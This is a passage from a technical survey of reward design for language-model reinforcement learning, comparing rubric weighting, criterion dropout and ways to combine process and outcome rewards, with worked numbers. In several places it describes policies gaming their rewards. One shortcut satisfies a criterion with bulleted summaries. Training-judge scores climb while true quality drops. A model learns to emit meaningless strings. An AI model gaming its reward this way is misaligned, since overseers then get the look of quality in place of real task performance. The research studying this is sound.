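The theory behind RRD helps explain why the effects on accuracy are small. Shen, Qiu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that the weighted criteria prefer the worse answer. The bound falls as this ratio rises:

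$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

In this formula, $\mu$ describes how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the criteria's errors. Suppose three criteria are equally informative, and the errors of two have a correlation of 0.9. With every entry of $\mu$ set to 1, the ratio is 1.88 for equal weights, 2.00 for whitened weights, and 2.05 for the best possible weights (0.53, 0.53 and 1). So even when criteria overlap strongly, reweighting them improves accuracy only slightly.

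Making criteria contribute equally can also do harm. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a related setting. The researchers measured how much a judge's score for a criterion rises, on average, when a response actually meets it. This rise varied between criteria, so criteria with equal weights did not contribute equally to the total. When the researchers used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same rise, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent on one dataset and from 14.87 to 12.39 per cent on another. One reason is that the judge often assesses criteria with a small rise poorly, and rescaling magnifies its errors. A formula that raises the weight of an unusual criterion carries the same risk.

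### Dropping similar criteria together

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, without changing the weights. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. The method is meant to stop the policy from relying on a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to appear well organised.

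Overlap weakens this protection, because a copy of a dropped criterion can still reward the same behaviour. If a rubric repeats a requirement in $r$ criteria and the program drops each independently with probability $f$, the requirement disappears with probability $f^r$. With three criteria and a dropout rate of one half, this happens in one step out of eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the requirement disappears in half of the steps.

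Block dropout prevents the double count only when the program drops the block containing the overlapping criteria. In the earlier example, all three criteria still count whenever the program keeps the recommendation block. If it keeps each block half the time, the average totals before normalisation are 1 for answer A and 1.5 for answer B, the same ratio as without dropout.

The researchers trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. A small model judged the rollouts during training, and a stronger one judged answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising and reached 72 per cent. The next table gives the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400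 and 600.

| Share of criteria dropped (8 billion parameters) | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

These figures are for criteria dropped one at a time. Block dropout improved the stronger judge's scores further for every model size and both subjects, but the researchers trained each version only once. Block dropout also removes more of the variation in the reward at the same nominal rate, so it acts partly like a higher dropout rate, though the researchers argue that this does not explain the whole gain.

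They also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ most. Its medical score was 27.0 per cent, lower than the score for training with no intervention. Shen, Liu and colleagues found that POW3R did worse than ordinary GRPO, averaging 52.98 compared with 54.77. Their own formula also uses $\sigma_k$ to give more weight to criteria that vary more, but it reduces the weight of criteria that vary in the same way as each other.

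### Criteria that depend on each other

Some criteria overlap because one makes sense only if another holds. For example, a response should not earn much for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such relations as a graph in a method called GEAR. A language model's judgement gives each criterion $i$ a probability $p_i$ that the response meets it. GEAR then lowers this probability if the criteria it depends on, its parents, are unlikely to hold:

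$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if the parent fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion applies only when the parent holds. Suppose use of evidence has a probability of 0.9, and correct facts, its strong prerequisite, has a probability of 0.3. The adjusted probability for evidence is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40, so the sum for the two criteria falls from 1.2 to 0.70.

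Across three benchmarks and three training runs, GEAR averaged 72.6 with a Qwen model and 73.9 with a Llama model, compared with 66.4 and 66.6 for a plain weighted sum. Hard gating, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, did worse than the plain sum with both models (64.0 and 64.1). GEAR's softer reduction may help because a judge's verdict on a prerequisite can be wrong.

These gains do not come from removing duplicates, and GEAR can strengthen an overlap. If the probability of correct facts rises from 0.3 to 0.9 in the example, the plain sum rises by 0.6, but GEAR's total rises by 1.03 because GEAR also restores the credit for evidence. Correct facts then have about 1.7 times as much influence as in the plain sum, which is the same kind of extra weight that gating creates. If two criteria are paraphrases of each other, a designer should merge them instead of making one a prerequisite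 of the other.

### Similar wording or correlated scores?

Developers can find overlap by comparing the criteria's wording or their scores. Comparing the wording requires no rollouts, and the result does not change as the policy learns. Yang, Guo and colleagues group criteria by wording for block dropout, and RRD also uses the text, filtering out repeated criteria with a language model.

Comparing the wording of criteria can miss overlap, because the same behaviour may satisfy criteria that are worded very differently. For example, a bulleted summary may earn credit for both "is well organised" and "highlights the main risks". Criteria with similar wording can also measure different things, as "explains the benefits" and "explains the drawbacks" do. If a program merged these two into one criterion and the three recommendation criteria into another, answers A and B would tie at 1 to 1.

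Correlated scores reveal the effect of the bulleted summary only if the rollouts differ. If every rollout fails two identical criteria, their correlation can't be measured, and *MatrixReward* treats it as zero. Once the policy learns the behaviour, both criteria start adding reward at the same time. A program that estimated its criterion weights before then would count the behaviour twice.

Two criteria can have correlated scores even if they measure different things. For example, a criterion for the reasoning and one for the answer may agree on most rollouts. A formula based on correlation then gives the reasoning criterion less weight, even on rollouts where the two differ, such as when the model guesses the right answer. As with the two graders discussed earlier, the scores alone don't show whether the criteria repeat each other or agree independently.

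Yang, Guo and colleagues used verdicts from an earlier run to test how well grouping criteria by their scores could work. For each dropped criterion, they found its highest correlation with any criterion still in the reward. This averaged 0.41 when the program dropped criteria independently, and 0.07 when it used groups formed by joining criteria whose verdicts had a correlation of at least 0.6. The 0.07 is a best case, because the groups used in training were based only on the criteria's wording.

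Qian and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence, meaning and scores, when choosing between revised versions of criteria. They wanted criteria that separate good responses from bad ones and on which different judges agree, so the comparison did not directly test for overlap. When they chose by scores alone, 17.84 per cent of the selected criteria did not fit the task. Checking meaning first and then using scores removed all of these. Average accuracy was 49.9 per cent with this combined approach, compared with 49.0 for scores alone and 48.4 for instructions about meaning alone. Their full method handles overlap in the same order, first rejecting criteria that repeat each other in meaning and then penalising those whose scores follow the same pattern across six sample responses.

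## Can the process reward be built to add only what the outcome reward lacks?

A designer who trusts the outcome reward can remove the shared component from the process reward and add only what remains, the residual process reward. When the outcome is 0 or 1, the training program can compute this residual by subtracting the average process score of rollouts with the same outcome from each process score.

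Suppose four rollouts for one prompt have outcomes of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and process scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. The correct rollouts average 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.6. Subtracting each group's average from its scores leaves residuals of 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. The original scores have a correlation of 0.53 with the outcome, while the residuals are uncorrelated with it because they average zero in both groups.

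### What the subtraction changes

With a weight of 1 on the outcome and 0.5 on the process score, the plain sum averages 1.4 for correct rollouts and 0.3 for wrong ones. A correct answer thus raises the average reward by 1.1, although the designer set its weight to 1. Replacing the process scores with their residuals makes this difference exactly 1. It doesn't change the reward gap between two rollouts with the same outcome, so the process reward keeps its full weight where the outcome reward cannot distinguish them.

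Symmetric whitening instead divides the shared component between the two rewards. At a correlation of 0.53, it would lower the weight on the unpredicted part of the standardised process reward from 0.5 to 0.24. Cholesky whitening that leaves the outcome reward unchanged subtracts the same component as the residual method, but then scales the remainder, including its noise, to a variance of 1.

The residual works well when a reliable answer checker is combined with a fallible PRM, because the PRM's estimate of whether the answer is correct is then redundant. The subtraction also removes PRM error shared equally by the wrong rollouts. If the PRM overrated both wrong rollouts by 0.2, their scores would be 1.0 and 0.6, but their residuals would still be 0.2 and −0.2. The residual is a poor choice when the outcome score comes from an unreliable judge, because the PRM's estimate of correctness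 is then a second measurement worth averaging with the judge's.

Small groups limit the method. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its residual is zero regardless of how good its reasoning is. If all eight have the same outcome, the program subtracts the group's mean, and the process scores alone determine the update.

The residual also no longer reinforces the outcome reward, which matters when the process weight is large. In the example, the better wrong rollout scores a higher total reward than the weaker correct one once the weight on the residual exceeds 3.3. With the original process scores, the weight would have to exceed 10.

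Several recent designs try to make a process reward complement an outcome reward. The evidence for them is mostly benchmark accuracy, with few measurements of how much the two rewards overlap.

### Centring only the wrong answers

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the residual. Their method, PROGRS, subtracts the average process score of the wrong rollouts from each wrong rollout and leaves the correct ones as they are. If $S_i$ is the process score of rollout $i$, $R_i$ its outcome, and $\mu$ the average score of the wrong rollouts for the prompt, then

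$$\tilde S_i = S_i - \mu(1-R_i), \qquad A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda \tilde S_i$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the normalised outcome advantage and $\lambda$ is the process weight. The formula is meant to stop the PRM from rewarding fluent solutions with wrong answers. In one example, a wrong solution to an optimisation problem had a process score of 0.736. The wrong rollouts for that problem averaged 0.643, so the solution's bonus fell to 0.093.

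Centring only one side raises the correlation with the outcome, as the four rollouts show.

| Process reward | Correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts | Correlation with the outcome | Average lead of correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.2 |
| Residual | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| PROGRS | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.93 | 0.8 |

The reason is that the centred score equals $S_i + \mu R_i - \mu$. The last term is the same for every rollout of the prompt, so PROGRS has the same effect as using the original process score and adding $\lambda\mu$ to the weight on the outcome. In training, wrong rollouts had an average process score of about 0.56, so centring increased the outcome weight by about $0.56\lambda$.

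Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces its noise. They rely on the fact that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's rollouts. That is true of all rollouts together, but not of the wrong ones alone. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta(1-p) = -\nabla_\theta p$$

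For a fixed $\mu$, subtracting $\lambda\mu$ from the rewards of wrong rollouts adds $\lambda\mu\,\nabla_\theta p$ to the update, which pushes the policy towards correct answers. This may be useful, but it increases the weight on the outcome as well as reducing noise.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the hardest problems in MATH. The outcome-only baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They also tested PROGRS without centring and without its coherence penalty, which lowers the process score when the PRM's confidence jumps between neighbouring steps. The figures are averages over ten runs.

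| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, 8 rollouts | 68.4% | 48.8% | 31.3% |
| Outcome only, 16 rollouts | 69.7% | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| PROGRS, 8 rollouts | 74.9% | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| PROGRS without the coherence penalty | 71.8% | 50.5% | 33.5% |
| PROGRS without centring | 67.8% | 54.0% | 30.8% |

Without centring, adding the process reward gave slightly worse results than outcome-only training on two of the three tests. In another comparison, with four rollouts per prompt, the researchers subtracted one mean from all process scores instead of centring only the scores of wrong answers. Subtracting a single mean gave 63.8 per cent accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 74.1 per cent for PROGRS, but did slightly better on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

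These two formulas differ only in the extra weight on the outcome, apart from a constant for each prompt. The large gap on MATH-500 therefore suggests that the process reward had too much influence relative to correctness. A run with the original process scores and a larger outcome weight would have tested this directly, but the researchers did not include one.

They tried centring the correct rollouts as well, which gives the full residual. They report, without giving figures, that this reduced performance in preliminary experiments because it brought correct and wrong solutions closer together. This suggests that the full residual is a poor choice at the process weight they used, but it does not show whether a lower weight would have solved the problem.

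The gains also depended on model size and group size. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS reached 81.5 per cent on MATH-500 with eight rollouts but 70.9 per cent with four, while one outcome-only baseline reached 77.3 per cent. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured accuracy, response length and the spread of process scores among wrong rollouts, but not the correlation between process score and outcome.

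### Shifting every step by the outcome

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, aim to align the process reward with the outcome. Their program splits a response at points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token, and a PRM scores each segment between 0 and 1. For a token in a segment with score $s$, the advantage is

$$A_t = \frac{s-0.5}{0.289} + (R-\bar R)$$

The first term standardises the score using the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The second term is the rollout's outcome reward minus the group average, applied to every token in the rollout. Ding and colleagues describe this as shifting the distribution of process advantages by the outcome advantage. Because the two terms are added, any information about correctness in the PRM scores is still counted twice.

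We can apply the formula to the four rollouts, treating each as a single segment. PRPO uses outcome rewards of 1 and −1, plus a length penalty that we can ignore here.

| Rollout | Process advantage | Outcome advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, score 0.9 | 1.38 | 1 | 2.38 |
| Correct, score 0.7 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.69 |
| Wrong, score 0.8 | 1.04 | −1 | 0.04 |
| Wrong, score 0.4 | −0.35 | −1 | −1.35 |

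The average gap between correct and wrong rollouts is 2.69, of which the outcome term contributes 2 and the process term 0.69. One wrong rollout has a slightly positive advantage because the formula compares PRM scores with a fixed 0.5 instead of the group's average of 0.7.

On MATH, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 64.4 per cent accuracy with PRPO, compared with 61.2 per cent with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0 per cent with PRPO and 69.8 per cent with GRPO. The researchers chose a separate stopping point for each run, and for the smaller model they stopped GRPO after 2 epochs and PRPO after 8. Those two runs therefore differed in training length as well as in reward.

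Another of their comparisons happens to test counting the process reward twice. A baseline called PRM-Avg adds the average process score to the outcome reward. When they used PRPO on top of this baseline, the PRM scores entered through both the outcome term and the process term. Compared with PRPO alone, this raised accuracy from 64.4 to 66.0 per cent with the smaller model but lowered it from 72.0 to 70.6 per cent with the larger one. These differences are only eight and seven answers on a test of 500 problems, so the results show no clear benefit or harm.

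The ablations vary how the program splits and normalises the response. Splitting it at random points gave an accuracy of 2.4 per cent, and equal segments gave 29.8 per cent. Normalising with the average and spread of the current PRM scores reached 64.0 per cent, but accuracy fell almost to zero from the sixth epoch. In a run with the process term alone, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write short, meaningless strings. This suggests that PRPO needs an outcome reward, but not that the overlap helps. Ding and colleagues did not measure the overlap.

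### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate avoids adding the two rewards. Agrawal and colleagues let the answer checker determine the update whenever a group contains both correct and wrong rollouts. They use the PRM only when all the rollouts for a prompt are wrong. For step $j$ of rollout $i$, the advantage is

$$\tilde A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} A_i^{\text{GRPO}} & \text{if the outcomes differ}\\[4pt] \dfrac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma_c} & \text{if all are wrong}\end{cases} \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} s_{i,k}$$

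Here $s_{i,k}$ is the PRM score of step $k$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in the group. If all the rollouts are correct, the advantage is zero, as in GRPO.

The process reward therefore adds a learning signal exactly where the outcome reward has none, so no prompt's update contains both. However, the PRM cannot influence groups with mixed outcomes, so in the shirt problem, a correct answer based on an unfounded guess would receive the same advantage as one based on sound algebra.

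The next table averages the results on six mathematics benchmarks for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of the PRM's step scores, no outcome | 10.0% |
| Product of the PRM's step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Sums of later step scores, no outcome | 21.7% |
| Single step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 25.3% |
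| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Both ways of using the step scores gave much higher accuracy when the PRM acted only on groups without a correct answer. About 70 per cent of the improvement over GRPO came from one benchmark, AMC. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy rose from 42.0 to 43.6 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20 and 12 per cent, but these are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark.

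They also tested adding the outcome, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, to each step's process reward on every prompt. Larger weights did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, especially on GSM8K and AMC. This is some evidence for keeping the rewards separate. But if the program also added the rewards of all later steps to each step's own, as VeriGate does, the weighted outcome would have counted ten times for the first step of a ten-step solution, so the test may be weak evidence about an ordinary weighted sum.

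VeriGate's process advantage sums positive scores, so a step followed by many others gets more credit than one near the end. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if every sum for a prompt rises by the same amount. But raising every step score by 0.1 adds 1 to the sum at the start of a ten-step solution and 2 at the start of a twenty-step one. The proof therefore does not rule out the step inflation seen with other summed PRM scores.

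To check for reward hacking, the researchers scored the policies' responses with a PRM that was not used in training. VeriGate's responses averaged 0.14, compared with 0.03 for a policy trained on the product of PRM scores, although both policies answered correctly less than 2 per cent of the time. The researchers also plotted both rewards throughout training but did not report their correlation.

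### Paying only for new evidence

A process reward can also count the same thing again from one step to the next. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in agents that search the web and write research reports. These tasks have no single correct answer to measure progress against, so the paper measures it against the rubric later used to grade the report.

After each visit to a web page, a judge model decides how much the page adds to the evidence for each criterion. It compares the page with a list of the points that earlier pages supported. For each criterion, the page earns 0 if it adds no support, 0.2 if it adds partial new support, and 0.5 if it adds valuable new evidence. The program sums these scores over all criteria, up to a limit of 1, and then adds the newly supported points to the list.

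Suppose a rubric asks for the causes and costs of a flood. The first page the agent visits explains the causes well and earns 0.5. The second repeats that explanation and earns nothing, though it would have earned 0.5 if the judge had assessed it alone. The third adds one new detail about the causes and a full estimate of the costs, so it earns 0.7. A search also earns credit if it leads to a useful page, and a smaller amount for relevant excerpts from pages the agent did not visit.

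The program normalises this credit over all the research turns for a question and adds the result to the outcome advantage on those turns. For the final report, it uses only the outcome advantage. The history prevents a fact from earning credit at every turn, but the credit still overlaps with the outcome reward, 70 per cent of which comes from scores on the same rubric. An agent that finds support for more criteria will probably also write a report that satisfies more of them. The same model judges the pages and the report, so any bias it has can enter both rewards.

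With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on four research benchmarks rose from 58.2 with GRPO to 61.7. The ablations used three of the benchmarks.

| Change to the full method | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Remove the process advantage | −3.5 |
| Remove the outcome advantage from research turns | −2.3 |
| Ignore the history of earlier evidence | −3.0 |

Without the history, process credit would therefore have improved on GRPO by only about half a point. Most of the benefit came with the rule that evidence must be new.

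Zhu and colleagues measured repetition between turns by having a judge score the same page visits with and without the history. When the judge rated a page's evidence as valuable without the history, adding the history reduced the score to zero in 20.9 per cent of cases for the GRPO agent and 12.0 per cent for the agent trained with process credit. A judge without the history therefore often rewards the same evidence twice, but these figures do not measure the correlation between the process credit and the outcome reward.

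Another ablation gave each turn a share of the credit from later turns, with a discount factor of 0.95 per turn. The average over four benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 59.9. This fits the earlier argument that summing later gains hides which step was useful. But summing also made the process advantages larger, because the program did not normalise them again, which may explain part of the drop.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply a similar rule where the correct answer is known. After each reasoning step, they measure the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to that answer. If this value is $\ell_k$ after step $k$, the step earns its marginal information gain:

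$$g_k = \max\Big(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big)$$

A step earns credit only if it makes the correct answer more likely than at any earlier point. Suppose the answer's log-probability starts at −2.0 and is −1.2, −1.7, −1.3 and −0.8 after four steps. The credited gains are 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.4. If every rise earned credit, the policy would receive 1.7 instead of 1.2, because it would also get credit for regaining the 0.5 it lost in the second step.

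The gains always add up to the best value reached minus the starting value, so a solution that comes close and then goes wrong keeps its credit. In such cases the reward can differ from the outcome, though the difference may be small in practice. Wang and colleagues took 84 solutions to school mathematics problems and estimated how often the policy succeeded when it continued from them. The summed gain had a rank correlation of 0.67 with this success rate. It separated solutions with a rate above one half from the others with an area under the curve of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The difference between the final and initial log-probabilities did equally well.

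Wang and colleagues report these figures to show that the gain measures useful progress, but the figures are also evidence of a large overlap between the gain and an outcome reward. Some of the agreement may reflect how easy each problem was, as in the consulting benchmark, because the solutions came from different problems.

### Separate rewards for separate parts of the output

Wang and colleagues also limit which tokens each reward affects. They apply the process advantage only to the reasoning and the outcome advantage to the whole response. The mask keeps process credit away from the answer tokens, but every reasoning token still receives both rewards:

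$$A_{\text{reasoning}} = A^{\text{out}} + 0.01\,A^{\text{process}}, \qquad A_{\text{answer}} = A^{\text{out}}$$

The small weight limits the double count much more than the mask does. Both terms are normalised, so even if the process reward were an exact copy of the correctness reward, it would add only 1 per cent to the weight on correctness. The mask also does not assign credit to individual steps. The program adds up a rollout's gains and then gives every reasoning token the same process advantage. A variant that distributed the credit among the steps averaged 64.4 per cent on four text benchmarks, compared with 64.9 per cent for the summed version.

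The full method beat outcome-only GRPO by 2.2 to 11 points on eight datasets, with one run for each comparison. It also trains the policy to reproduce its own correct solutions, which could help regardless of the process reward. In a separate test on four text benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 63.9 per cent with the outcome and format rewards, 64.9 with the process reward added, and 65.1 with the training on correct solutions added as well. The researchers did not test the method without the masks, so these results cannot show whether separating the tokens helped.

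A stricter separation would give the reasoning only a process reward and the final answer only an outcome reward. No token would then receive both, but the model would no longer learn from the outcome reward which reasoning leads to good answers. *Dr.Credit* tested this arrangement in an ablation that removed the outcome advantage from research turns and kept it for the report, and the average score fell by 2.3 points. In this case, the outcome reward helped on the research turns even though it probably overlapped with the process reward there.

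Strict separation makes more sense when the two rewards conflict. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) try to train a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look suspicious. Their method, SEAR, encourages the model to consider harmful interpretations in its reasoning before it gives a safe answer. One reward increases with the harmfulness of the reasoning, up to a limit of 0.3, and the other increases with the safety of the answer. Both use scores from the same moderation model.

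Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the total to every token. The answers became safe early in training, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, beyond what the method required. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. They conclude that each reward should apply only to its own segment.

Their experiment tracks the two scores and the helpfulness of the answers, but it does not measure how much the rewards overlap. The results support separating rewards that encourage opposite behaviour in different parts of a response, but they do not show that separation would help when both rewards favour correct solutions. Separation also does not make the rewards independent, since both still change the parameters of one model.

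### Multiplying instead of adding

When the process score is multiplied by the outcome, good reasoning counts only if the answer is correct. For the four rollouts, the products are 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0.

The effect on the weights depends on whether the product replaces the outcome reward or is added to it. If the product is the only reward, the outcome is counted once. If the product is added to the outcome reward, the gate increases the overlap, as it did with the format reward, and the added term's correlation with the outcome rises from 0.53 to 0.98. With a weight of 0.5 on the product, a correct answer is worth 1.4 on average, compared with 1.1 in the plain sum.

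Using the product alone also lets a fallible PRM override a reliable answer checker. Suppose the PRM mistakenly gives the second correct rollout a score of 0.1. The rewards are then 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The second rollout falls below the mean, so GRPO makes it less likely even though its answer is correct. Adding half the product to the outcome reward gives 1.45, 1.05, 0 and 0, which keeps both correct rollouts well above the mean of 0.63.

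Multiplying the two rewards also leaves no learning signal when every rollout in a group is wrong. VeriGate uses the PRM in those groups, which is the opposite of giving process credit only for correct answers.

Wang and colleagues multiply rewards for a different purpose when they train models on questions about images. A model may guess the correct answer from the question alone, so they compare how likely the answer is with the real image and with a blank one. They multiply both the process reward and the correctness reward by

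$$v = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5(\ell_{\text{real}}-\ell_{\text{blank}}-0.1)}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{real}}$ and $\ell_{\text{blank}}$ are the average log-probabilities of the correct answer with the real image and with the blank one. If the real image makes no difference, $v$ is 0.38, and if it raises the log-probability by 0.5, $v$ is 0.88. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 59.0 per cent with this factor and 56.1 per cent without it, again in single runs.

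The common factor gives the two rewards a new shared component, because it makes both higher when the response depends on the image. Wang and colleagues intended the factor to affect both rewards, but they did not measure how much it changed the correlation between them.

A designer can gate a process reward without creating an overlap by first subtracting the average score of the correct rollouts. With $\bar S_{\text{correct}}$ as that average, the total is

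$$T_i = R_i\big(1 + 0.5\,(S_i - \bar S_{\text{correct}})\big)$$

The four totals are 1.05, 0.95, 0 and 0. Correct answers still average 1, better reasoning raises a correct answer's reward, and wrong answers cannot earn process credit. The process part is 0.05, −0.05, 0 and 0, which is uncorrelated with the outcome. This is the residual process reward applied only to correct rollouts, so unlike PROGRS, it does not rank wrong answers. It also needs at least two correct rollouts before it can distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. None of the experiments above tests this version.
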